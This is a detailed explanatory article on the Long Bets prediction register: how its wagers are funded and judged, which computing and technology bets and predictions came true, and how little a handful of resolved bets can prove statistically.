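# Long Bets wagers on computing and AI: which came true, and what the record shows

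## How a Long Bet is made, funded and judged

Long Bets is a public register of predictions and wagers about the long-term future. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, has run it since 2002. Anyone may register a dated claim on a matter of social or scientific importance, and anyone else may offer to bet against it. The pot goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Entries cover physics, sport, politics, finance and technology, and have included computing from the start. Bet 1, between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is about whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which one is the machine.

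Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly started the project. Brand had founded the early online community the Well, and Kelly was then editor at large of the technology magazine Wired. Two grants from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos made the launch possible, according to Business Insider. The site was open by 25 March 2002, when Hal Finney (2002) posted a summary of its rules online in *Long Bets Foundation*. Early accounts like Finney's mention a separate Long Bets Foundation, which was a partial spinoff from Long Now, according to the website Centauri Dreams.

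Wired introduced the project to a wider public in its May 2002 issue. In the article *Long Bets*, Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002) complained that people usually risk nothing when they make predictions, and that only the few predictions that come true are remembered. Money and a public record were supposed to change that. They also hoped the accumulated bets would show which kinds of claims are easy or hard to forecast, and which kinds of forecasters are reliable.

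Kelly saw a somewhat different benefit in public wagers, which he thought sharpen the bettors' reasoning and deter the halfhearted. In an essay printed with the launch article, he cited the 1980 wager in which the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would not rise over ten years. Simon won, and Kelly thought the bet had done more to change opinion than anything Simon wrote. When Kelly listed the aims of Long Bets again in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, he named responsible prediction, long-term thinking and clearer logic, but no longer included finding out which forecasters are right.

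### From prediction to bet

Every bet starts as a prediction. The predictor states a claim, sets an end date at least two years away, with no maximum, and writes an argument for why the subject matters and why the claim will come true. Publication costs $50 and requires Long Now's approval. Under the current Long Bets rules, Long Now then keeps the entry online permanently, along with comments and votes from users registered under their real names. Users cannot change their votes.

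A challenger who thinks a prediction is false writes a counter-argument and proposes a stake. The prediction becomes a bet only if the predictor accepts the challenger and the two agree on a sum. Both then sign an agreement with Long Now and pay their stakes. Because predictors can refuse, an unopposed prediction on the register doesn't mean that everyone agreed with it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer with a long record of scored forecasts, went through the open predictions in 2017 for *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* and found about 41 that looked worth betting against. Few or none of the predictors accepted Branwen's offers.

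At the end date, a bet gets a winner, but a prediction gets no official ruling and the money behind it goes towards upkeep, as a research fellow on the project explained in *prediction will eat itself* (2006). Long Now sometimes comments on predictions informally. Looking back at claims about 2020, the Long Now Foundation (2020) answered "yes and no" to a prediction that people would be able to buy tickets to space, at least as far as the Moon, over the counter. A bet could not be settled with that answer because the rules allow no partial wins.

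Both sides of a bet must stake the same amount. The minimum was $1,000 each at launch and is now $200. Long Now had lowered it by 2008, when a bet on whether a woman would join a team in one of the big North American men's leagues had total stakes of $500. The site lists the two stakes added together, so the $20,000 shown for *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) means $10,000 each. The odds are always even because, according to the rules, "Odds-making is for gamblers, not the game here." Long Now also hopes that a plain win or loss will force the bettors to write clear terms.

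### Where the money goes

Much of the design comes from American gambling law. The stakes count as donations to Long Now, and bettors can deduct them from tax as soon as they pay. Long Now puts the money in its Farsight Fund, which is invested in a mutual fund managed by Capital Research and Management Company. Half of the growth goes to Long Now for running the service, and the other half stays with the stakes until the bet ends.

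Because the stakes are already a donation, Long Now cannot legally guarantee that they will reach the winner's charity, but it has a strong incentive to send them there because the process is public. A living winner may name a different charity when the bet ends. If the winner has died and the charity has closed or changed radically, Long Now may choose the nearest substitute.

In *Long Term Bets*, Jeff Kaufman, who writes about charitable giving, treats Long Now's half of the growth as a fee. With 2% inflation and a 4% real return, that fee comes to about 41% of the final pot in a 30-year bet, and it approaches half as the term lengthens. In exchange, Long Now checks the bettors' terms and settles their disputes. Kaufman thinks this makes most sense for people who trust each other very little.

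### Deciding who won

If both bettors are alive and agree on the result, their judgment is final. If they disagree or one has died, Long Now decides. This procedure has not changed since the launch. At the end of 2009, with several entries about to fall due, Alexander Rose (2009) explained in *Long Bets in 02010* that Long Now first contacts the bettors and asks for their own assessment. He also invited the public to comment on the pending cases. (Long Now adds a zero to the year to encourage readers to think in spans of ten thousand years.)

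Good terms leave the judge little to decide. Keith and Haughey (2011) bet on whether the web address of their own bet would still work eleven years later. They specified the date (22 February 2022), the exact address to enter and the sentence that must appear on the page, and agreed that an automatic redirect to another address would count as working.

Exact terms can still fail when they rely on somebody else's data. The parties to Bet 117, on the adjusted cost of energy, agreed to settle it using figures published by the US Department of Energy. *Long Bet* (Alexander Rose, 2007) reports that the department posted its numbers in the first quarter of 2006 but quickly withdrew them, because deceptive data from the scandal around the energy company Enron had corrupted several years of its statistics. The bettors waited more than a year for the department to correct them. In September 2007 Long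 Now announced that Steve Kurtz had won, and both sides accepted the result.

The delay was harmless here, but it shows a risk that careful drafting can't remove. Over ten or twenty years, an agency can revise a data series or stop publishing it, and then the bettors have to settle the bet in good faith or Long Now has to decide. In 2017, Branwen knew of no complaint about the judging of the nine or so bets that had ended. That is a small sample, though, and a bet is easy to judge when both parties agree.

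### Why bettors are always right half the time

The overall success rate of bettors on Long Bets doesn't measure their forecasting skill. Each finished bet has one winner and one loser, so the rate is always 50%, whether the bettors are skilled or guessing.

Unlike the two sides of a bet, unopposed predictions can all come true or all prove false, so their overall record is informative in a way that an overall score for bettors could not be. Branwen found that false predictions outnumbered true ones by more than three to one.

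Wins can be compared between predictors and challengers or, more usefully for technology, between optimists, who say that a change will arrive by the bet's date, and sceptics, who say that it will not. A predictor can word a claim either way, so treating every win for a predictor as the arrival of the technology would misread a good part of the record. Kapor, the predictor in the Turing test bet, was a sceptic who claimed that no machine would pass. In a bet on pilotless passenger planes by 2030, the predictor, Craig Mundie of Microsoft, was the optimist, and the challenger, Eric Schmidt of Google, was the sceptic.

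Because the stakes are even, a bet suggests only that each side thought it was more likely than not to win. A bet also needs two people on opposite sides of 50%. If one person thinks an event is 60% likely and another is certain of it, neither will bet against it, and the register has no record of their disagreement. Bettors don't have to give a probability either, so nobody can check their calibration, meaning whether events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

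### How sure a bettor has to be

On purely financial grounds, a bet needs better than even odds to be worth making. To work out how much better, Branwen imagined a donor who cares only about how much money reaches a favourite charity. The donor can bet a sum b on Long Bets, or keep it in shares and give it away after t years. Branwen assumed that shares return 7% a year and that the Farsight Fund returns 3%, and called the 3% an optimistic guess because Long Now takes half of the growth.

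A donor who wins the bet sends the charity both stakes plus growth, or 2b × 1.03^t. A donor who loses sends it nothing. Shares would have produced b × 1.07^t for certain. If p is the donor's chance of winning, the bet does better only when

2p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t

The sum b cancels out, so the size of the stake makes no difference. What remains is that p must exceed half of (1.07/1.03)^t, which grows by almost 4% with each year of the bet. The threshold is 54% for a two-year bet and 73% for a ten-year bet. It reaches 100% after about 18 years, and for longer bets even a donor who was certain to win would do better with shares.

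The 18-year limit depends heavily on the guess about the fund's return. Branwen also tried a fund that earns nothing after fees, which lowers the limit to a little over ten years. Kaufman's *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) is more generous, assuming that the stakes earn the full 7% and that Long Now takes half of the growth. On a ten-year bet of $1,000 a side, the winner's charity would then receive about $2,967. The same $1,000 in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later gifts to charity, would have grown to about $1,967, so the threshold is 66%. The threshold keeps rising with time but never reaches 100%, so on these assumptions betting never becomes pointless, however long the term. The table extends both calculations to other terms, including the 27 years of the Turing test bet.

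| Length of bet | Branwen, fund earns 3% | Branwen, fund earns nothing | Kaufman, fund earns 7%, Long Now takes half the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 57% | 53% |
| 5 years | 60% | 70% | 58% |
| 10 years | 73% | 98% | 66% |
| 18 years | 99% | impossible | 77% |
| 27 years | impossible | impossible | 86% |

All of these thresholds apply to a bettor who places no value on money that goes to the opponent's charity. A bettor who places some value on it can be less sure of winning and still have reason to bet.

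On Branwen's main assumptions, a ten-year bet makes financial sense to both parties only if one puts the chance of the event above 73% and the other puts it below 27%. This excludes moderate disagreements and leaves bettors who are very sure of opposite outcomes. Half of them will be wrong, so if each were 73% confident, they would be overconfident as a group by 23 percentage points, whatever happened. That overconfidence comes from how the rules select bettors and is not a discovery about forecasting.

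But probably few people do this sum before they bet. The science writer John Horgan and the physicist Michio Kaku had an 18-year bet on whether anyone would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics, which Horgan won by saying no. By Branwen's reckoning, each of them needed to be 99% sure. The programmer who wrote the original Long Bets software gave a likelier explanation in a comment on *Long Bets by Confidence Level*. The programmer accepted the arithmetic but thought it irrelevant, because people make Long Bets to state a position clearly and in public, not to raise more money for a charity. If so, a stake is weak evidence of the bettor's confidence, and the register will tend to attract people whose reputations are tied to one side of an argument.

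### How big the register is

On 25 February 2017 Branwen counted 29 bets, 9 finished and 20 still running, and about 207 outstanding predictions, or about seven for every bet. A fair number of the predictions had already expired or were too vague to judge. Entry numbers had passed 700 by then, so they don't show the total number of bets and predictions.

The 20 running bets held $1,041,800, including $1,000,000 for the investor Warren Buffett's wager that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds. The other 19 shared $41,800, nearly half of it in the Turing test bet. Branwen saw almost no activity over the previous decade and blamed the compulsory even odds, the poor return on stakes, and a lack of upkeep and publicity. He recommended that Long Now close the project.

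Nine results are very few for the purpose that Wired announced. If optimists and sceptics were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as seven to two would occur by chance about 18% of the time. One side would have to win eight of the nine to make chance an unlikely explanation. At least six more bets reached their end dates between 2017 and 2022. With fifteen results, one side would need twelve wins to meet the same standard, and those fifteen include every subject on the register.

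## The computing wagers that have come due

Six wagers on computing and related technology have passed their end dates. The wagers on weblogs, online video and the survival of a web address have known winners. Wired also reported a bet on printing books in shops, but this was probably never a formal Long Bet. Neither Long Now nor the bettors seem to have announced a result for a wager on Russian software. A wager on driverless cars in Las Vegas ended in 2024, and the best evidence of its result comes from another forecasting site.

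### Weblogs against the New York Times, 2007

In 2002 Dave Winer, chief executive of the weblog software company Userland, bet $1,000 that weblogs would rank higher than the New York Times site in Google searches on the top five news stories of 2007. Martin Nisenholtz, chief executive of New York Times Digital, bet the same amount against him.

Winer argued that publishers were employing fewer writers while readers were learning from the web to expect more information. He complained to Baer and colleagues that the Times knew only three stories about his industry: Microsoft was evil, Java was the future and Apple was dead. He thought informed people would turn to amateurs they trusted. Nisenholtz replied that readers needed an unbiased, accurate and coherent source, and that a news organisation could provide one far more consistently than private individuals could. He also saw little new in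 weblogs, since the Times had printed individual opinions for a century, and he said it could run weblogs of its own.

The two men hadn't said who would choose the top stories, what counted as a weblog, or which words to search for on Google and on what date. When the bet fell due, they asked the Long Now Foundation to settle it. The foundation took its stories from the Associated Press's list for the year, the only list either bettor had suggested. It counted any site people would have recognised as a weblog in 2002, including commercial ones, and for the Times it counted only pages on nytimes.com. Winer won by four searches to one, and the money went to his chosen charity, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web.

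The blogger Rogers Cadenhead had already run the same searches on the day the Associated Press published its list. In Workbench's *Long Bet Winner* (2007), he also found that Winer had won, but by three to two. The table gives the position of each side's highest-ranked page in both counts, where 1 is the top of Google's results.

| Search | Best weblog, Long Now | Times, Long Now | Best weblog, Workbench | Times, Workbench |
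|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech killings | 10 | 26 | 9 | 30 |
| Mortgage crisis | 10 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
| Iraq War | 5 | 24 | 17 | 20 |
| Oil prices | 38 | 172 | 42 | 15 |
| Chinese exports | 3 | 57 | 19 | 20 |

Both counts produced the same winner, but the measure was unstable. For oil prices, the Times was 15th in one count and 172nd in the other. Cadenhead's overall result depended on a difference of one place in the search on Chinese exports. In the Virginia Tech search, his winning weblog page was an entry about the Associated Press list itself. In one of Long Now's searches, the International Herald Tribune, which the Times owned, came ninth, just above the best weblog. If Long Now had counted it as part of the Times, Long Now's score would also have been three to two.

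The comparison favored Winer because one newspaper had to outrank the best-placed weblog on the web. But Cadenhead found that at least one major American news outlet ranked above the leading weblog in all five searches. He also found that Wikipedia, a year old when the men made their bet, beat both sides in four of the five.

Long Now also tried a broader comparison, between commercial news sites and sites written by their users, including Wikipedia. The best commercial page had an average position of 1.8, and the best user-written page averaged 8.8. Long Now thought this was a clearer test of the bettors' underlying question, and Winer would have lost it. The journalist Mathew Ingram objected to the question as well, because it implied that either weblogs or the Times would replace the other. Winer's win is therefore good evidence that weblogs had become prominent by 2007, but not that readers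 had come to trust amateurs over professionals.

### Video on demand, 2010

The digital-media consultant Jim Griffin predicted that by 2010 a profitable video-on-demand service for consumers would "offer 10,000 titles to 5 million subscribers". Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft Research, bet at least $1,000 against him in 2002.

Bell doubted that enough people would have a connection of at least one megabit per second, or that any codec, the software that compresses and decodes video, would be good enough to give a television-quality picture. He also objected that five million people wouldn't want to watch films on a PC while checking their email, an argument that Jason Griffey, a librarian who wrote about the result in November 2010, particularly enjoyed.

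But Bell argued mainly from the industry's record. He thought something like video on demand should already have been possible in 2002 over cable, telephone lines or satellite. Companies had spent years developing the technology and trying business models, and still nobody could buy it. "Progress has been nil," he wrote, and he expected another decade without it.

Bell had been right about this before. *The Lack of PC-based Video-Telephony* (Bell, 2002) lists a 1993 bet he made against the computer scientist Raj Reddy and others, who expected video on demand to have 500,000 subscribers by 1996. Bell described his record against optimists as perfect. He lost when he was the optimist, having bet that half of new PCs running Microsoft systems would come with a videophone by April 2001. He blamed wishful thinking. He still expected personal video calls to be in regular use within a decade, but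 said not to ask him to bet on it.

Griffin's threshold was ten times the one Bell had beaten in the 1990s, but the bet allowed eight years instead of three. In 2002 Netflix posted DVDs to customers and had no streaming service. By October 2010 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, was calling it primarily a streaming company that also offered DVDs by mail. The Mary Sue's *Netflix Wins a Bet from 8 Years Ago* reported that Netflix had settled the bet in Griffin's favour. The company expected to end the year with more than 19 million subscribers, nearly four times the number required.

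The other conditions were less straightforward. The Mary Sue's figure of more than 100,000 titles was for DVDs by mail, which doesn't establish that 10,000 were available on demand. Netflix reported profits for the whole company, including the DVD business. Visitors to the Long Bets site had spotted both problems years earlier. In June 2002 one asked whether the video-on-demand division had to make a profit by itself, and doubted that it would even by 2020. In May 2003 another asked whether Netflix would qualify if it reached five million subscribers while still sending its films by post.

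Bell was clearly wrong about bandwidth and codecs, since Netflix could not have become mainly a streaming company unless both were adequate. His objection about PCs was irrelevant because Griffin hadn't specified what screen people would use. Bell's underlying mistake was to treat a long run of failures as a guide to the next eight years, though the same reasoning had served him well over three years.

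### Books printed in the shop, 2010

Jason Epstein, a former editorial director of Random House, expected bookselling to change just as quickly. He predicted that by 2010 more than half of the books sold worldwide would be library-quality paperbacks printed on demand at the point of sale. Wired reported that the stake was $1,000 and that his opponent was Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols.

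Epstein thought that readers would keep to paper because a physical book is cheap, portable and almost indestructible. He expected machines costing about $100,000 each to print and bind books for customers on the spot, so that kiosks in airports and corner shops could sell almost any title. Cerf thought that paper was unnecessary and that people would read on the devices they already used every day. He forecast that half of all books would be delivered electronically by 2010.

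Both forecasts were wrong. In 2010 publishers still printed most books in bulk before anyone bought them, and e-books were a minority of sales. Cerf was right about the direction of change but expected it much too early. He would have won the wager anyway, because a challenger wins if the predictor's claim fails.

There was probably no formal wager to win. Rose's list of the entries due in 2010 does not include Epstein's claim among either the bets or the predictions. It does include an unopposed prediction close to Cerf's view, that more than half of books would be read on digital devices. *Bibliography (211)*, the list of links for Branwen's survey of Long Bets, places the two claims next to each other among the expired predictions, both dated 2005 to 2010. The likeliest explanation is that the men agreed to a bet for the magazine but never completed it under the Long Bets rules, and that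 Epstein's claim was registered three years later without a challenger, so nobody won when it failed.

### Russia as the leader in software, 2012

Another wager in Wired had a larger stake, $5,000 a side. Esther Dyson, an investor whose holdings included several Russian startups, predicted that by 2012 both The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times would call Russia the world leader in software development. Bill Campbell, chair of the software company Intuit, bet against her.

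Russia sold $431 million worth of software in 2001, according to Wired, compared with $6.2 billion for India and $96.6 billion for the United States. Dyson thought Russia had more unused mathematical talent than anywhere else. She expected its programmers to learn to organise firms, training and loans, and customers with hard programming problems to then go to Russia for creative solutions. She did not forecast that Russia would overtake either country in sales. Campbell answered that the United States would lead as long as there were business opportunities.

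Dyson and Campbell meant different things by leadership, and the terms didn't specify which counted. The bet depended on what two newspapers printed. A columnist's passing remark might have won it for Dyson even if Russian sales had stayed tiny, while Campbell could have proved his side only by searching ten years of both papers. Russia did not become the leader in software by any ordinary measure, so Campbell was very probably right. But without an announced ruling or a concession from Dyson, it would be wrong to record a win for him.

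### The web address that survived, 2022

Bet 601 began in February 2011, when Jeremy Keith, a web developer and writer, predicted that the bet's own web address would be gone in eleven years. According to the Long Now Foundation, he made the prediction because he thought it far-fetched that Long Bets would still be around to judge wagers decades later. He called link rot, the tendency of links to stop working, "the entropy of the web".

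Matthew Haughey, founder of the community weblog MetaFilter, accepted the challenge the next year, after Keith spoke about it at a conference in New Zealand. Each man staked $500. Haughey argued that the web had matured and anyone with moderate technical knowledge could now keep a site running with stable addresses.

The page was still there on 22 February 2022. The Long Now Foundation announced that Haughey had won and that the money would go to the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of old web pages. Keith was happy to lose. He wrote that he had made the prediction partly out of mischief, but that the typical lifetime of a web address was still shockingly short. People rent their domain names, and anyone who publishes on a company's site depends on that company.

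Haughey also thought the bet had mostly tested the durability of Long Bets, rather than what it was meant to test. That criticism is fair, because an organisation devoted to long-term thinking had promised to keep the page online and would have looked foolish if it had let the page disappear. Still, the result wasn't quite certain, as Branwen described the site in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* as having been "effectively unusable for several years".

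Evidence about ordinary links supports Keith's pessimism. Long Now cited a 2021 study of links in New York Times articles published between 1998 and 2019. A quarter of the links to specific pages were completely inaccessible. In a smaller sample of links that still worked, one-eighth led to pages that had changed significantly from the original.

### Driverless cars in Las Vegas, 2024

The latest of the six wagers began in 2016 with a claim that driverless cars would be "commercially available" in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024. Under the terms, trips "may be point to point outside of the city center" and no passenger could be required to take manual control. The claim appears in Branwen's list of links between active bets due in 2022 and 2025, so it seems to have had a challenger by early 2017.

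Reddy had already bet Bell in 1993 that self-driving cars would be on sale in 2003. The Las Vegas claim was more modest in one respect, since it required only a taxi service in a single city, not cars that people could buy.

The best evidence of the result comes from Metaculus, a website where users give probabilities for future events. Barnett (2020) posted a copy of the question there in *Longbets series*, and 126 people made forecasts. By the end they gave the claim a 1% chance, and Metaculus resolved it as No in February 2025. This doesn't bind Long Now, whose own decision has not been found, but it makes a win for the challenger very likely.

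Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox opened its Las Vegas service to the public on 10 September 2025, more than fifteen months after the deadline. Even if it had opened in time, it might not have met a strict reading of the terms. Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers didn't have to take control. But Zoox began with free rides between a limited set of destinations, and a strict judge could have refused to call that commercially available. The clause about trips outside the centre could also mean either that passengers must be able to travel between any two points there, or only that a service limited to such trips would count.

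On a generous reading, the claim came true in September 2025. Metaculus users seem to have been stricter. After Zoox opened, they gave an 85% chance to a rerun of the question with a deadline in May 2029. If they had thought Zoox already qualified, the figure should have been close to 100%. A service that charged fares and let passengers choose their own destinations across the city would clearly satisfy the claim, but it would not change the result of the bet, which ended in 2024.

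### The results together

The three known winners are two predictors, Winer and Griffin, and one challenger, Haughey. The challenger in the Las Vegas bet probably won too, which would give predictors and challengers two wins each. Winer and Griffin were optimists, and the Las Vegas challenger was a sceptic. Neither label fits Keith or Haughey, who bet on whether something that already existed would last.

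This tally makes the optimists look more accurate than they were because it leaves out the claims about printed books and Russian software. All five claims other than Keith's predicted that a change would happen by a certain date. Two came true, although the one about Netflix did so only on a lenient reading of its terms. The claims about printed books and driverless cars failed, and the one about Russian software very probably did too.

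| Claim | Years ahead | Winner | Predictor or challenger | Optimist or sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weblogs outrank the New York Times site, 2007 | 5 | Winer | Predictor | Optimist |
| Profitable video on demand with 5 million subscribers, 2010 | 8 | Griffin | Predictor | Optimist |
| Most books printed at the point of sale, 2010 | 8 in Wired, 5 on the register | None; apparently an unopposed prediction, which failed | Does not apply | Does not apply |
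| Two newspapers call Russia the leader in software, 2012 | 10 | No announced result; Campbell likely | Challenger, if Campbell won | Sceptic, if Campbell won |
| Bet 601's web address disappears, 2022 | 11 | Haughey | Challenger | Does not apply |
| Driverless cars commercially available in Las Vegas, 2024 | 8 | Probably the challenger, going by Metaculus | Challenger | Sceptic |

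## Unchallenged predictions and what larger studies of forecasts found

Most claims on Long Bets never became wagers, and as a group these did badly. In 2017 Gwern Branwen reviewed the outstanding predictions due before 2035, on all subjects, and graded those that had already expired. Although Branwen judged generously, skipped the hardest cases and set aside claims too vague to judge, *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* reports more than three times as many false predictions as true ones. Branwen's list of links, which is in the same order as the review, suggests that 10 were right, 33 were wrong and 19 were undecided.

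People who register a prediction presumably think it is more likely than not to come true, so if they had judged their chances correctly, more than half of the predictions would have come true. Only 23% of the graded ones did, and the figure would be only 47% if all 19 undecided predictions had also come true. Branwen concluded that the predictors were systematically overconfident and that betting against all of them would have made a considerable profit. With equal stakes on the 43 graded predictions, a challenger would have won 33 bets and lost 10, provided the predictors had agreed to bet.

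Some of these failures are weak evidence of how well serious forecasters do. One predictor expected lasers to replace the fuel in every power plant by 2010, and Branwen complained that Long Now should never have approved many of the entries. Predictors also get publicity for their $50 fee, so some may have published claims they privately doubted. One person graded the predictions and did not publish a reason for each grade.

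Four of the ten true predictions were that something would continue or would not happen. For example, one was that shops would still sell music CDs in 2015, and another was that the United States would avoid hyperinflation. Nearly all of the false predictions were that something would change.

The Long Now Foundation's informal grades for nine predictions about 2020 follow a similar pattern. It answered yes to two, "yes and no" to the one about space tickets, and no to six, although two of those six still had a few months left. Both successful predictions were about the growth or falling cost of renewable energy, which were already well-established trends.

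### Ten computing predictions

The table lists grades for ten expired predictions on computing and related technology. Each prediction specifies a checkable number, ranking or machine, and has either a published grade or a source that supports one. The predictions are not a random sample, so the share that came true does not estimate the success rate of such predictions in general. The table omits, for example, a prediction that nobody would market a fully autonomous car to the general public by 2025, because its wording doesn't make clear whether selling rides counts. By then Waymo, Google's sister company, was selling rides to the public but not cars.

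| Claim | Result | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Dial-up under 5% of US households by 2010 | True | None |
| Over half of books read on digital devices by 2010 | False | Right direction, much too early |
| Over half of books printed at the point of sale by 2010 | False | Wrong direction |
| Quantum computer of over 100 qubits on sale by the end of 2010 | False | Too early, by months or by about eleven years |
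| Over half of the internet's root servers outside the US by the end of 2012 | False, or true if copies count | Unclear terms |
| 75% of enterprise software revenue from subscriptions in 2012 | False | Right direction, too early |
| More internet requests from phones and embedded devices than from PCs by 2015 | True | None |
| Microsoft the most valuable listed company by 2015 | False | Too early; it reached first place in 2018 |
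| Facebook no longer the leading social network by daily users in January 2016 | False | Wrong direction |
| Self-replicating manufacturing machines commonplace by 2020 | False | Has not happened yet |

The results follow Branwen's grouping except in the first and last rows. Branwen left the dial-up prediction undecided, but official figures settle its main claim. *New Commerce Department Report Shows Broadband Adoption Rises*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), reports that 3% of households had dial-up in 2010 and 68% had broadband. Dial-up's share is below 5% even among only the households that had one or the other.

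Dena (2004), in *Banking on the Future*, attributes that prediction to Bob Rosenberg. The root servers sit at the top of the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. Branwen's grade makes sense if each of the 13 official names counts as one server, since American organisations run most of them. But by 2012 the operators had installed copies of many of these servers around the world. If each copy counts, Rosenberg was probably right.

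Adrian Bowyer, who predicted self-replicating machines, had started the RepRap project to build a 3D printer that could make parts for another printer. The Morning News' *Mr. Bowyer's Fantastic Machine* describes his theory that, past a critical mass, the printers would spread by themselves. He wanted one in every home, and hoped they would do to manufacturing what the MP3 file had done to the music business. In 2017 Branwen put the chance of this by 2020 at zero and offered Bowyer a bet.

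*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* explains why Bowyer's goal is so hard. The smallest technological system that can reproduce itself is the entire economy, because every machine depends on parts and materials from other machines. People have built self-reproducing machines since the 1950s, but these needed complex manufactured parts and did nothing particularly useful.

A bettor can lose by being wrong about the date even when right about the direction. The people who expected software subscriptions and digital books understood where their industries were heading but got the date wrong, while the person who expected Facebook to lose its lead was wrong about the direction.

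Predictions that something will happen "by" a date also don't reveal when the forecaster set the date too late, because they count as true even if it happens five years early. Only forecasts that set the date too early show up as failures, so a register full of such predictions will make people look too optimistic about timing even if they err in the other direction just as often.

### The 100-qubit computer

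The quantum computing prediction shows how much can depend on a definition. In 2006 Brian Wang, who writes the technology blog NextBigFuture, predicted that by 31 December 2010 someone would sell a quantum computer "with over 100 qubits of processing capability", or sell its use as a service. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Quantum algorithms rely on entanglement between qubits, which means that describing each qubit separately leaves out part of their combined state.

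Shortly before the deadline, the Long Now Foundation's *The Qubits Entangle* quoted a Nature report that put the record at 12 entangled qubits. Long Now thought Wang's prediction was a good one, "just a few years off".

Wang counts the prediction as a success because D-Wave sold a 128-qubit machine to the defence company Lockheed Martin. But the companies announced the sale in May 2011, nearly five months after the deadline, so the prediction came true only if the machine qualifies and an earlier private agreement counts as the sale.

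It is harder to decide whether the machine qualifies. D-Wave had built a quantum annealer, which handles only optimisation problems. The user sets it up so that the best answer to a problem corresponds to the machine's lowest-energy state. The machine starts in an easily prepared state and changes gradually, ideally settling at or near its lowest energy, and the user then reads off the answer. A general-purpose quantum computer applies a programmed sequence of operations to its qubits and can run algorithms that D-Wave's machine could not, such as Shor's method for factoring large numbers.

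Some computer scientists doubted that quantum effects were helping D-Wave's machine compute. Aaronson objected in *Quantum computing in the newz* that D-Wave had not yet demonstrated entanglement between even two qubits. Without entanglement, he argued, nobody could explain how the machine might gain a quantum speedup. He was also unimpressed that the machine had beaten an ordinary computer on some problems, because D-Wave had spent about $100 million and ten years optimising special-purpose hardware.

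D-Wave's Geordie Rose later pointed to experiments that showed entanglement among two to eight qubits. In *Umesh Vazirani responds to Geordie Rose*, Vazirani replied that entanglement on such a small scale was not directly relevant to a speedup. He said that the one claim of large-scale quantum behaviour, which he and his colleagues had examined, had not survived scrutiny.

Wang's prediction required a sale and a number of qubits, not a speedup, so these objections don't quite settle it. A lenient judge could accept D-Wave's machine, which would make the prediction five months late. A judge who wanted a general-purpose computer would have had to wait for IBM's 127-qubit Eagle processor in November 2021. Branwen seems to have graded the prediction false, and based on the announced dates, it was false under either definition.

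### How little a few bets can prove

The resolved bets look more evenly split between optimists and sceptics than the unchallenged predictions. Optimists have won two computing bets, on weblogs and video on demand, and sceptics have won one, on Russian software. Long Now Foundation's *Long Bets 02013 Update* reports the judgment that Russia's software industry had failed to take the global lead, which means Campbell won. If the challenger also won the Las Vegas bet, each side has won two.

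Statisticians can work out how much such a score reveals about the optimists' true success rate, meaning the share they would win over a very large number of similar bets. The 95% Wilson interval is a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If optimists win a share p of n bets, the two ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The table applies this formula to the bets, to a hypothetical extra win for the optimists, and to Branwen's graded predictions.

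| Result | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists win 2 of 3 bets with announced results | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| Optimists win 2 of 4, counting Las Vegas | 50% | 15% to 85% |
| Optimists win 3 of 5, if they won one more | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 10 of 43 graded predictions come true | 23% | 13% to 38% |

With only two wins for each side, the optimists' true success rate could be anywhere from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Narrowing that range to between 40% and 60% would take about 92 bets. Branwen calculated that Long Bets had averaged 1.9 bets a year on all subjects. At that rate, 92 bets would take almost fifty years, and longer if only computing bets counted.

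Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the bets are independent and come from a random sample. By Branwen's count, most of the register's bets date from 2002 to 2005, and only about ten came later. Winer and Griffin both benefited from the spread of fast internet connections, so their wins are not independent tests of optimism about technology.

People also decide for themselves whether to bet and on what. Winer, Nisenholtz and Dyson, for example, all had business reasons for the sides they took. Nobody bets on a change that everyone expects, even if it turns out to be large, and many milder disagreements never become bets because the odds are even.

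Luu's *Futurist predictions* compared the records of several well-known forecasters and found that the economist Bryan Caplan had been right every time. Caplan did this mostly by making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of people's bad bets. His record shows that he is good at spotting bad bets, but not how well he would forecast questions that someone else chose.

### What larger studies found

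Researchers can avoid some of these problems by grading a whole collection of forecasts. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed a 1967 list by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be both good and timely. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field.

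That 80% is much better than the record of computing predictions on Long Bets. But Kahn and Wiener allowed up to 33 years for the innovations they predicted, while most of the Long Bets predictions in the table had ten or fewer. They also listed developments they thought very likely, which is less bold than predicting that half the world's books will change format within five years.

Who grades the predictions also matters. Hinesight, a blog by the futurist Andy Hines, reports that Kurzweil claimed 78% of his predictions were exactly right, 3% were wrong and the rest were close. Hines put his own and his colleagues' record at about 67%, and described Albright's results as sobering. The three sets of results cover different forecasts, so the gaps between them do not measure the effect of self-grading. But Kurzweil had an obvious interest in grading borderline cases generously, so 78% is not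 a reliable guide to his chances in the Turing test bet.

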